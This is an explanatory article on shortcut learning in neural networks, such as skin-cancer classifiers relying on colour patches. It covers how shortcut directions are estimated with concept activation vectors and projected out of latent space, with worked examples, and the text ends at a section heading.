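# Shortcut concepts as linear directions in latent space, and how predictions are made invariant to them

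## What a shortcut is and what a latent space is

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to rely on features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real bearing on the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a network that seems to recognise cows but fails when the cow is not on grass, because it has learned to rely on the grass. One family of corrections assumes that the grass corresponds to one or a few directions in the space of numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Engineers who can find those directions can edit the numbers, or the layers that process them, so that moving along the directions doesn't change the output.

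### Two medical cases

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains a public archive of skin lesion photographs, which many groups use to train cancer classifiers. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) noted in *Interpretations are Useful* that roughly half of the benign images show a colourful patch beside the lesion and none of the malignant ones do. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in 0 of 2,506 malignant ones. Rieger and colleagues call the patches band-aids, while Nauta and colleagues call them colour calibration charts. Whichever they are, a network can use them to predict the label, because every image with a patch in this archive is benign.

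Nauta and colleagues tested how much a classifier depends on the patches by training VGG16, a standard image network, and then pasting patches into 361 malignant test images, leaving out images where a patch would have covered the lesion. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the classifier detects, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Filling the same areas with artificial skin did not produce such large drops, which showed that the patches themselves were responsible, rather than the loss of the skin they covered.

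In the other case, a network estimates bone age from an X-ray of a child's hand. Radiologists place a lead marker, the letter "L", on the plate to record which side of the body it shows. The images in the Pediatric Bone Age dataset are scaled so that all hands appear at a similar size. A small child's hand is enlarged more than a teenager's, and the marker is enlarged with it, so a larger "L" indicates a younger child. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) found networks that used these markers. The clue is the size of the letter rather than its presence, and it was an unintended result of a sensible-looking processing step.

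*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes such a correlation, which is a property of the data, from a model's reliance on it. A correlation between the label and a feature irrelevant to the task is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, while others exist only in the sample, like the one with the patches. Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. For someone who wants to sort birds by habitat, the water in the background is relevant.

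Most of the literature on corrections uses "shortcut" more loosely to mean the feature itself, one that predicts the label in the training data but that the network should not use. Such a feature is also called an artifact, confounder, spurious feature, bias or Clever Hans feature. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' faces.

### Why ordinary validation misses it

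Developers usually check whether a network has memorised its training examples by scoring it on a randomly held-out part of the data, but this check does not detect shortcuts. The held-out images come from the same archive, with the same patches beside the same kind of lesion, so a rule based on patches works as well on them as it did in training.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In their training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the positions no longer matched. A network could solve the original task in at least three ways, by using shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three work on similar images, so testing on such images can't show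 which one the network uses. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that developers have the same problem when choosing between candidate models, because their validation data often contain the same correlation as the training data.

This inflates reported scores, as the skin lesion classifiers show. Rieger and colleagues measured their uncorrected network by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. It scored 0.93 on the whole test set and 0.87 on the images without patches. The network of Nauta and colleagues had a specificity (the share of benign lesions it correctly identifies as benign) of 0.750 on the whole test set and 0.537 without the patch images.

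The shortcut probably doesn't explain all of that second gap. When Nauta and colleagues painted skin over the patches in benign test images, specificity on those images fell from 0.999 to 0.788, still far above 0.537. The images with patches seem to be easier to classify anyway, as the group suspects. More importantly, none of these scores covers the dangerous case, a cancer next to a patch. The archive contains no such image, and neither does a random test set drawn from it, so images for this test have to be made.

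### Cutting the network in two

Nauta and colleagues also tried cleaning the training data by painting over every patch in the images and retraining. The new classifier was better, but inserting patches into malignant images still cut its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, possibly because it had never seen a patch and reacted unpredictably to one. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) edit the trained network instead, because retraining takes computing power and access to the original data.

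A network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Cutting the chain at a chosen layer divides the network into two parts. The first part, the feature extractor, takes an input x and returns a list of m numbers, a(x), called the activations. The second part, the head g, turns the activations into the output, so the whole network is f(x) = g(a(x)). The activations are also a point in an m-dimensional space, called the latent space. "Latent" means hidden, as the numbers are neither the input nor the output. Every photograph corresponds to a point in this space, and the head computes the output from that point alone.

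Usually, none of the m numbers stands only for band-aids. Several neurons may respond to the same concept, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, as Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. A direction is therefore an appealing way to represent a concept, because it combines many neurons in fixed proportions.

Three neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose a clean photograph of a mole has the activations a = (2, 1, 3), and suppose a band-aid raises the first two activations in the proportion 3 to 4 and leaves the third alone. The direction of that push, scaled to length one, is h = (0.6, 0.8, 0). To find how far the photograph already lies along h, multiply the matching entries and add them up:

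a · h = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2.

So the part of a that lies along h is 2h = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Subtracting it from a leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose dot product with h is zero. This subtraction, called orthogonal projection, removes everything along h and keeps everything at right angles to it.

If a band-aid next to the mole moves the activations by 5h, they become (5, 5, 3), which lies 7 units along h. Subtracting 7h = (4.2, 5.6, 0) gives (0.8, −0.6, 3) again. The photographs with and without the band-aid are now the same point, so any head, however complicated, makes the same prediction for both.

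Several shortcuts may need several directions, whose combinations form a subspace. Two directions, for example, span a plane. Projecting out the subspace means choosing perpendicular unit vectors that span it, computing the part of a along each, and subtracting all of these parts. If rulers in the photograph moved only the third activation, their direction would be (0, 0, 1), and removing both shortcuts would leave (0.8, −0.6, 0). Only one of the three dimensions would then remain, and if the third neuron also responded to something about the lesion, that information would be lost too.

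Projection changes the activations, but one can also leave them alone and change the head. A head is invariant along h if

g(a + ch) = g(a) for every a and every number c,

so that moving any distance along the direction leaves the output as it was. Take the simplest kind of head, one that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. With the weights (1, 1, 1) it gives the mole a score of 6 without the band-aid and 13 with it. With the weights (4, −3, 1) it gives 8 both times, because the weights are at right angles to h: 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. For a head of this kind that is the entire condition. A head with several layers has no single set of weights to check, and showing that it barely reacts to small steps around a few photographs does not establish invariance everywhere.

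### Three goals that are easy to confuse

"Removing the shortcut" can mean any of the following:

- The shortcut is absent from the activations, so that nobody could work out from a(x) whether the input contained it.
- The head ignores the shortcut direction, in the sense of the equation above.
- The output stays the same when someone adds the shortcut to the input, for example by pasting a band-aid into the photograph.

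The output of the head with weights (4, −3, 1) does not change when the activations move along h. The activations themselves are unchanged, and still lie 2 units along h for the clean mole and 7 units for the mole with the band-aid. Anyone with access to them could sort the photographs by whether they show a band-aid, and a new head trained on them can learn the shortcut again.

The output of a head that ignores h can still change when a band-aid is added, because a real band-aid also covers some skin and so may not move the activations exactly along h. If it also raises the third activation from 3 to 4, the same head gives 9 instead of 8. Bareeva and colleagues describe this complication in pictures of artificial birds. A green box that they inserted hid much of a bird's beak, so the activations could change because of the hidden beak as well as the box.

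A head that is sensitive to h can still give a stable output. With the weights (1, 1, 1), a band-aid that raises the first two activations by 3 and 4 and lowers the third by 7 leaves the score at 6, because the changes happen to cancel. There is no reason to expect them to cancel on the next photograph.

Whether a correction counts as a success depends on the goal. In 2023, Pahde and colleagues added the words "Clever Hans" to some training images of one class of skin lesion. They then corrected the resulting network, an EfficientNet-B0, with a method that adds the shortcut direction to the activations during further training. On test images that all carried the words, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 79.4%. They also computed heatmaps that divide the network's output among the pixels of the image. The share assigned to the words was 63.9% before the correction and 65.6% after it. Pahde and colleagues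 suggest that the method encourages the network to develop other strategies but does not directly penalise use of the words. Heatmaps are imperfect and do not exactly measure any of the three goals, but judged by them alone, this correction would have seemed a failure despite the large gain in accuracy.

### Where the idea came from, and the usual test beds

Researchers deleted directions from word embeddings before they used the idea against shortcuts. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied an embedding built from Google News articles, which assigns each word a vector of 300 numbers. The paper took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" minus "he", and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them. It then projected this gender direction out of words that ought to be neutral,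 such as the names of most occupations. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs), which estimate a concept's direction inside a network from examples with and without the concept. According to Delzer and Bender, CAVs were meant to measure how sensitive a network is to ideas that people can name. In 2022, Christopher Anders and colleagues applied CAVs to shortcut removal with Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which uses a CAV to capture the shortcut's direction and then adds or suppresses that component in the activations.

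Experiments on these corrections keep returning to four image collections:

- ISIC2019 has 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes, in which Bareeva and colleagues identified three natural shortcuts: band-aids, skin markers and bright reflections.
- Pediatric Bone Age consists of X-rays of children's hands, "L" markers included, from which the network has to estimate an age.
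- FunnyBirds is a framework for rendering artificial birds from five interchangeable parts, in scenes where the experimenters control the background objects and so know exactly which images contain a shortcut.
- CelebA is a large set of celebrity face photographs with yes/no labels for attributes such as blond hair.

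## The linear assumption and the evidence for and against it

The band-aid example worked out neatly because the band-aid moved the activations exactly along h. Bareeva and colleagues state two assumptions behind P-ClArC, the version of ClArC that projects the shortcut direction out of the activations. One is that adding the shortcut increases the activations along its direction, and the other is that all other concepts lie at right angles to it. Anyone who edits a single direction also takes something for granted about the head, so the linear assumption amounts to three claims:

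- Adding the shortcut to any input moves the activations along the same direction h.
- All other concepts lie at right angles to h, so clean inputs do not vary along it.
- The head responds to the shortcut through h and through nothing else.

Activations can move in the same direction by different distances. For example, a large band-aid may push them further than a small one. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish changes that share a direction but vary in length from the stricter case in which the whole change is identical. Projection only needs the shared direction, because it removes the whole component along that direction, whatever its size.

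If every shortcut moved the activations exactly along h, projection would work with any head, as it did for the band-aid. But real shifts are only roughly along h, so projection leaves a remainder that the head may still respond to.

### Reasons to expect linearity

The best argument for the linear assumption is that a classifier's last layer is itself linear. It computes the score of class k from the activations a as wₖ · a + bₖ. With two classes, the decision depends on the activations only through their dot product with w₁ − w₀, so features extracted by earlier layers can affect the decision only by moving the activations along that direction. Training therefore favours activations in which a weighted sum can pick out the useful features.

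Language models have a similar final step. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), the probability of the next word y after a text x is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where λ(x) is a vector for the text and γ(y) is a vector for the word. The paper proves that if the differences between paired words such as "king" and "queen" all point the same way, the log-odds of one word in a pair against the other are linear in λ(x).

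The argument is weaker for earlier layers. Bareeva and colleagues edit the activations after the last convolutional layer. In ResNet18, only an averaging step and one linear layer follow, whereas VGG16 has three more layers with nonlinear steps between them. Even the last layer only requires the shortcut images to be on the right side of a boundary, so the shortcut doesn't have to shift every image's activations in the same direction.

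Results from linear probes also support the linear assumption. A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a concept from a weighted sum of a network's activations. Bareeva and colleagues trained linear probes for 14 shortcuts in each of three networks, and the probes classified 88.6% to 100% of held-out images correctly. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) lists similar findings from language models for the truth of statements and for latitude and longitude.

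Superposition would explain why networks use directions in the first place. It is the hypothesis that a network stores many more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction and keeping these directions nearly at right angles. As Engels and colleagues restate it, the activations are a sum

a = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is zero for most inputs, and any two of the unit vectors vᵢ have a dot product between −δ and δ for some small δ. If "band-aid" is one of these features, adding a band-aid changes one of the strengths and moves the activations along one of the vectors.

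Linearity also may not be specific to one training run. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports a theorem that, under specific conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Perfect probe accuracy alone supports none of the three claims. Suppose a layer has two neurons, clean photographs have activations (0, 0), and a band-aid moves half of the photographs to (1, 2) and the other half to (1, −2). The rule "first activation above 0.5" detects every band-aid, but no photograph has moved along the direction it measures, (1, 0). Projecting out that direction leaves the band-aid photographs at (0, 2) and (0, −2), which a head can still distinguish from the clean ones at (0, 0).

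Concepts also don't have to be at right angles to each other for a probe to separate them. Suppose that a band-aid moves the activations along (1, 0) and a larger lesion moves them along (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away. A probe with the weights (1, −1) measures the band-aid perfectly, because the lesion's two contributions cancel. A probe can also pick up a concept that is correlated with its target. In an example from Park and colleagues, French text is disproportionately about men, so a probe for French could learn something about gender. In the ISIC archive, every colourful patch lies beside a benign lesion, so a probe for patches could learn what benign lesions look like.

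A probe is a classifier separate from the head, so it does not show whether or how the head uses the same information. In the earlier example, the output of the head with weights (4, −3, 1) did not depend on the band-aid, although a probe on the same activations would have detected it easily.

Part of the trouble is that a shift and the weights that measure it are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of m numbers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* by changing the coordinates. If an invertible matrix A transforms the activations, a shift v becomes Av, but a probe's weights w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings.

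A probe can detect a concept accurately even when its weights point in a very different direction from the change the concept causes in latent space. Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how closely two directions align. It is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one, so it is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular directions. In EfficientNet-B0, the probe of Bareeva and colleagues recognised skin markers in held-out photographs with 100% accuracy. But the weights of a probe of the same type had a cosine similarity of only 0.056 with the change caused by pasting in a marker, which means the two were about 87 degrees apart. Training the probe on the pasted pictures themselves raised the similarity only to 0.088.

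### Testing for a common direction with pairs

A more direct test inserts the shortcut and looks at what moves. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, took a picture x, added a shortcut to get x̃, and recorded the change in activations, Δa(x) = a(x̃) − a(x). Their shortcuts were a timestamp on everyday photographs, extra brightness in hand X-rays, and a message hidden in the least significant bits of skin photographs. They then compared the changes with an estimated direction h in two ways. The sample-wise alignment takes the cosine for each of the n pictures and averages the results:

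s = (1/n) Σ h · Δa(x) / ‖Δa(x)‖.

The overall alignment averages the changes first and takes a single cosine:

s̄ = h · m / ‖m‖, where m = (1/n) Σ Δa(x).

Here h has length one and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. In VGG16, the best estimates of h had overall alignments above 90%, while sample-wise alignments were generally lower.

The example with two neurons shows how much s and s̄ can differ. The changes were (1, 2) and (1, −2). Each has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with h = (1, 0), so s is 0.45. The sideways movements cancel in the mean, which is (1, 0), so s̄ is 1 even though the change for each photograph includes a sideways movement.

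The size of each change in activations also matters. Dreyer and colleagues observe that a black timestamp on a dark background barely alters the picture. The resulting change in activations is small and can point in almost any direction. Such a picture counts as much as any other in s but hardly at all in s̄, because large changes dominate the mean. If these pictures cause a low s, it probably does little harm, since a tiny change in activations will rarely alter the prediction. Large changes that point in different directions can produce the same score, and they are a real problem.

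A high overall alignment is therefore weak evidence for a common direction. If h is the mean change, s̄ equals 1 however much the individual changes differ. The 90% figures show only that a good estimation method recovers the average change. For a single picture whose change has cosine c with h, projecting out h leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the change's length, which is 89% for a cosine of 0.45 and still 44% for a cosine of 0.9.

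*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) models the scatter of normalised activation differences in language models with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. The distribution has a mean direction and a parameter for how tightly the differences cluster around it. The best-fitting mean direction is the normalised sum of these differences, which is also the direction with the highest possible s.

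Even when the differences for a concept cluster tightly around one direction, that direction may hold for only one kind of picture. Sonthalia and colleagues examined 46 vision networks with concepts such as the step from two to three, shown as dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits or spheres. They matched each picture of two with a similar picture of three, then measured the cosine between each pair's difference in representation and the mean difference of the other pairs. Within one kind of picture, the cosines almost always exceeded a baseline of random pairs. When the mean came from one kind of picture and the differences from another, they exceeded it less often, in 46.9% of comparisons for two to three, 18.3% for dry to wet and 81.7% for ancient to modern.

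The cosines for counting differed a lot between networks. In a network trained on labelled images, they were between 0.45 and 0.59 within a kind of picture and at most 0.05 across kinds. In SigLIP, a network trained to match images with text, they were 0.65 to 0.86 within a kind and 0.17 to 0.54 across kinds. Some of the scatter must come from the matching, because the paired pictures were different photographs rather than edits of the same one. The number three is also more abstract than a band-aid. Still, someone who estimates a band-aid's direction on photographs of pale skin should check it on dark skin before relying on it there.

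### Features that need more than one direction

Some features don't fit on a line. Engels and colleagues found that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months likewise. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal coordinate limits its vertical coordinate to two values.

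To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced the model's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activations to their average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations. Mistral answered only 31 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly and Llama only 29, but both did much better with months, where the circle also affected the answers.

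Removing one direction from such a feature achieves little. If day number α sits at the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), projecting out the first coordinate leaves the second, which still differs for each of the seven days. Projecting out the whole plane removes the circle. Engels and colleagues regard these features as linear in one sense, because they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and deny only that one dimension is enough.

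It is also disputed whether the days form a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B places "very early on Monday" a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges this interpretation. It takes 32,799 passages of web text that end in a weekday and swaps in each of the seven days, to separate movement around the ring from shifts caused by the preceding words. The answer matters little for removing the information, because deleting the plane deletes it whether the days form a ring or seven separate points.

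Shortcuts that come in several versions, such as patches in different colours, may need several dimensions. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent a category in a language model as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with corners. A polytope with k corners spans up to k − 1 dimensions. A shortcut also needs more dimensions if its direction differs between kinds of picture, so one with unrelated directions in four kinds would need four.

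Curvature is harder to deal with. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) assumes that the activations of natural inputs lie on a manifold, a possibly curved surface with fewer dimensions than the latent space. Near each point, it approximates the surface with a flat subspace estimated from the point's nearest neighbours. Because the relevant directions change from place to place, it uses these local estimates for nonlinear erasure. A fixed subspace can still contain a curved feature, but if the curve winds through many dimensions, the subspace has to be large, and projecting it out also removes everything else in it.

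### What "at right angles" depends on

Bareeva and colleagues found that clean images do vary along the shortcut direction h. Superposition, the hypothesis that makes a common direction plausible, also gives a reason to expect this variation. A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions at exact right angles, so if a network stores more features than that, some of them must overlap. Even small overlaps can add up. If thirty other features are active at strength 1, and each has a dot product with h of either 0.1 or −0.1 at random, their total along h will typically be about 0.55 in either direction.

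The angles between directions also depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose that some feature of the lesion has the direction u = (0.8, −0.6, 0), at right angles to h = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the band-aid example. If we double the first neuron's activation and halve every weight that the head applies to it, the network computes exactly the same outputs. But h becomes (1.2, 0.8, 0) and u becomes (1.6, −0.6, 0), so their dot product is now 1.44 and the angle between them drops from 90 to about 54 degrees.

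This affects the correction as well as the description. In the original network, projecting out h leaves u unchanged. In the rescaled network, it subtracts about 0.69 times the new h for every unit of the lesion feature. Two networks that made the same predictions on every picture can therefore make different ones after the same correction.

Park and colleagues point out that training a language model does not establish the ordinary dot product as the right way to measure angles in its final layer. Training depends on the vectors only through the probabilities of words, and multiplying the word vectors by any invertible matrix A and the text vectors by (A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves those probabilities unchanged.

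Their remedy is a different inner product, a rule that, like the dot product, defines lengths and angles. Under their causal inner product, concepts that can vary independently, such as French versus English and male versus female, are at right angles to each other. They estimate it from the model's word vectors, assuming that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, one such concept reveals little about another.

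With this choice, separable concepts are at right angles by definition, so finding those right angles in a model shows little. The forum critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that they appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry of nested categories to how often words appear near one another, and concludes that this geometry need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

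### Whether the head has another route to the shortcut

Bareeva and colleagues put a green box into a third of the training pictures of one class of artificial birds and labelled those pictures as the other class. An EfficientNet-B0 trained on this data classified only 6.1% of the test birds with a box correctly. The network evidently kept reacting to the box after P-ClArC had removed the box's direction, since it then classified only 3.0% of those birds correctly but still recognised 91.6% of the birds without a box.

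This doesn't prove that the head has a separate route. The estimated direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the change that the box caused. At that similarity, suppressing the direction leaves about half the length of the change in place, and the head may have been responding to that remainder. Bareeva and colleagues conclude that suppressing a single direction may not always be enough, which is true under either explanation.

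After the projection, their VGG16's accuracy fell from 27.3% to zero on birds with a box and from 98.8% to 59.9% on clean birds. These scores match those of a network that gives the same answer to every picture. In that case, the projection broke the classifier, and the result is not evidence for or against other routes.

Language models have more places where a concept might be represented. Engels and colleagues set the rest of the activations to their average because the model might also use "backup" circuits, other parts of the network that can compute the same answer. They also found that the model copies the starting day or month to the last position in the text around layers 15 to 17, after which edits at the original word have much less effect.

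## Estimating the shortcut direction from labelled examples

The direction h is unknown, so engineers estimate it with a CAV, computed from images labelled as containing the shortcut or not. The two common ways of computing a CAV can give almost perpendicular results from the same images and labels. The difference between the two methods explains how a probe can recognise skin markers perfectly even though its weights point about 87 degrees away from the change that a marker causes.

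### From images to a unit vector

The first step is to choose a layer at which to cut the network. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating Neural Space* that the best layer depends on the shortcut, because networks learn simple concepts such as colours and edges in early layers and more abstract ones such as band-aids closer to the output. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer of every network because they thought separate concepts were most likely to have separate directions there. Pahde and colleagues corrected their convolutional networks at one of the last three convolutional layers. The drawback of a late cut is that the remaining head may be a single linear layer, and the layers before the cut may already have combined the shortcut with other evidence for the class.

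The next step is to collect activations for images with and without the shortcut. Both kinds of image can come from the training data. Bareeva and colleagues, for example, used every ISIC photograph with a given shortcut and up to five times as many without it. Such examples don't isolate the shortcut, because photographs with a band-aid also differ from the rest in other ways, including the diagnosis.

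The alternative is to make pairs of images, one with the shortcut and one without. For each ISIC shortcut, Bareeva and colleagues took 1,000 clean photographs from the classes in which the shortcut occurs and pasted in shortcuts cut from other photographs. For the artificial birds, they rendered 1,000 images with a green box and 1,000 without. Pairs take more work and require a shortcut that can be inserted convincingly, but subtracting one image's activations from the other's cancels whatever the two images have in common.

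A convolutional layer needs an extra step, pooling, because it computes the same features at every position of a coarse grid over the image. The last convolutional layer of ResNet18 has 512 of these features, called channels, at 7 × 7 positions, which gives 25,088 numbers. Treating each number as a separate neuron would give a band-aid in the left corner a different direction from one in the right corner. Pooling instead reduces each channel to a single number, usually its average or maximum over the grid. The direction then has 512 entries, and a correction can apply it at every position.

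Average pooling weakens the signal from a small shortcut more than max pooling does. If a band-aid raises a channel from 0 to 1 at 4 of the 49 positions, the channel's average rises by only 0.08, while its maximum rises by 1. But ResNet18's final layer receives only the average, so average pooling loses nothing that this layer could use.

The last step is to fit a vector to the pooled activations and labels and scale it to unit length. By convention, the vector points from the images without the shortcut towards those with it.

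### Two regressions that run in opposite directions

Let the label tᵢ be 1 if image xᵢ contains the shortcut and 0 if it doesn't. A filter CAV is the weight vector of a linear classifier that predicts this label from the activations. If the classifier is ridge regression, the weights w and a constant b minimise

Σ (tᵢ − w · a(xᵢ) − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The sum measures how badly the weighted activations predict the labels. The other term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, infinitely many weight vectors would usually fit the labels perfectly when the layer has more neurons than there are images.

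Other linear classifiers also produce filter CAVs. The usual choice is a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the widest gap between the two sets. Logistic regression models the probability that the shortcut is present, and the lasso uses a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. Each requires choosing a setting like λ. Dreyer and colleagues tried eleven values between 0.00001 and 100,000.

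A pattern CAV comes from the reverse regression, which predicts the activations from the label. Here the vectors h and b minimise

Σ ‖a(xᵢ) − tᵢh − b‖².

This splits into m separate problems, one for each neuron, and each is an ordinary straight-line fit. The solution for n images is the covariance of activations and label, divided by the variance of the label:

h = cov(a, t) / var(t) = Σ (a(xᵢ) − ā)(tᵢ − t̄) / (n var(t)),

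where ā and t̄ are averages over all the images. There is no λ to choose.

For a yes/no label, this is just the difference between two averages. Suppose that a fraction p of the images contains the shortcut, so that t̄ = p. Write ā₊ for the mean activations of the images with the shortcut and ā₋ for the mean of those without. In the covariance, each image with the shortcut has the factor 1 − p and each image without it has the factor −p. Adding up the two groups gives

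cov(a, t) = p(1 − p)(ā₊ − ā) − p(1 − p)(ā₋ − ā) = p(1 − p)(ā₊ − ā₋).

The variance of a label that is 1 with frequency p is also p(1 − p), so dividing leaves

h = ā₊ − ā₋.

Because the group sizes cancel, a shortcut's rarity does not by itself change the direction of h. Coding the labels as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 halves the length of h without changing its direction.

The covariance formula is still useful when the label isn't yes or no. In the hand X-rays, for instance, t could be the size of the lead "L", since that size reveals the child's age. Pahde and colleagues also note that the regression form can incorporate prior knowledge. If one expects only a few neurons to respond, for example, one can add a penalty that keeps most entries of h at zero.

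### Why the best separating weights point away from the shift

The explanation comes from brain research, where neuroscientists train linear classifiers to tell from electrodes or scans what a person is doing. Many then interpret the weights as a map of the regions involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that this interpretation can be badly wrong. Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The weights are equal in size, although the second channel contains none of the signal of interest.

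A filter must therefore amplify the signal and suppress everything else that varies. Haufe and colleagues observe that the signal's own pattern would be the best choice of weights if the filter only had to amplify the signal, but that suppressing disturbances pushes the weights towards being perpendicular to the strongest ones. In an image classifier, a disturbance could be any other feature that affects the same neurons, such as lesion size or skin colour.

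A small example shows how much the two answers can differ. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the shortcut shifts their activations by exactly (1, 0). Everything else about the images makes each neuron vary with variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two. Half of the images contain the shortcut.

Only the shortcut differs on average between the two sets, so the difference of their means is (1, 0), and the pattern CAV matches the shortcut direction exactly.

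To find the filter, take weights of the form (1, v). The shortcut raises the weighted sum by 1 whatever v is, so the sets are easiest to separate when the remaining variation is smallest. Its variance is

1 + v² + 2 × 0.8 × v,

which has its minimum at v = −0.8. The filter is thus proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from the shift.

The filter is clearly the better detector. Along (1, 0), the means of the two sets are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1. With the filter's weights, (1, −0.8), the means are still 1 apart, but the standard deviation falls to 0.6. If the variation follows a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the means classifies about 69% of images correctly along (1, 0) and about 80% with the filter.

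The filter is much worse as a direction to remove. Scaled to length one, it is (0.78, −0.62), and the shift (1, 0) has a component of 0.78 along it. Projecting out the filter direction turns the shift into (0.39, 0.49), which has 62% of the original length. The projection also removes variation from the second neuron, which is unrelated to the shortcut.

This angle depends on λ. In the example, the ridge weights are proportional to (1 + λ/n, −0.8), so a very large λ would turn the filter almost back to (1, 0). In general, as λ grows, the ridge direction approaches the covariance of activations and label, which is the pattern CAV. But people usually choose λ by how well the classifier predicts held-out labels, which favours values that let the filter cancel the noise.

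The pattern CAV is also exact only on average. With 100 images in each set, the second entry of the difference of means has a standard error of about 0.14, and an error of that size would rotate the estimated direction by 8 degrees. Such errors add up over hundreds of neurons, so estimating a weak shortcut's direction requires many examples. Pairs avoid this error because the variation shared by the two images cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

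One can also recover the pattern from a filter. Haufe and colleagues prove that, for a single signal, the pattern is proportional to Σw, where w is the filter and Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. In the example, the shortcut adds 0.25 to the variance of the first neuron, because half of the images are shifted by 1. The multiplication gives

(1.25 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, 0.8 × 1 − 1 × 0.8) = (0.61, 0),

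which points along the true shift again. The formula also shows when the distinction hardly matters. If the neurons were uncorrelated and had equal variances, Σ would only change the length of w, and filter and pattern would agree.

Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue. A surgeon who cut where the filter weights were large might remove healthy tissue and miss the part that mattered. The same weights work well in a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, because the device only has to read the brain's state as accurately as possible. Deleting a shortcut from a network's activations is more like the surgery, because it requires knowing where the shortcut is represented, not just how to detect it.

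### What happens when one neuron has a larger scale

The filter can go wrong even when the noise is uncorrelated. Pahde and colleagues simulated a concept that shifts the activations along the first of two axes, with uncorrelated noise of equal size on both, and then multiplied all values on the first axis by 1,000. The difference of means grew with the shift and kept the right direction, but the filter fitted by logistic regression turned away from that direction.

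In the previous example, the same rescaling changes the shift to (1000, 0). The weights (1, −0.8) must then become (0.001, −0.8) to give the same predictions, by the rule for changes of coordinates that Yao, Li and Liu described. The new weights are 89.9 degrees away from the shift. Pahde and colleagues prove the result for logistic regression without a penalty. Even when the true filter has the right direction, a small error in the second weight becomes a large angle after the rescaling.

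Real neurons differ in scale. When Pahde and colleagues compared CAVs with the true change in activations neuron by neuron, the filter CAVs deviated more at neurons with high variance, but the pattern CAVs did not. Rescaling the neurons before training the classifier helps, though they note that people often skip this step. In VGG16, filter CAVs trained on rescaled activations came closer to the true direction for both the ISIC photographs and the hand X-rays, but the pattern CAV was still closer.

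When a strong noise disturbance was rotated around the plane, the filter turned away from it and the pattern stayed where it was. The same happened in a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a hundred more disturbances.

### Alignment with the change a shortcut causes

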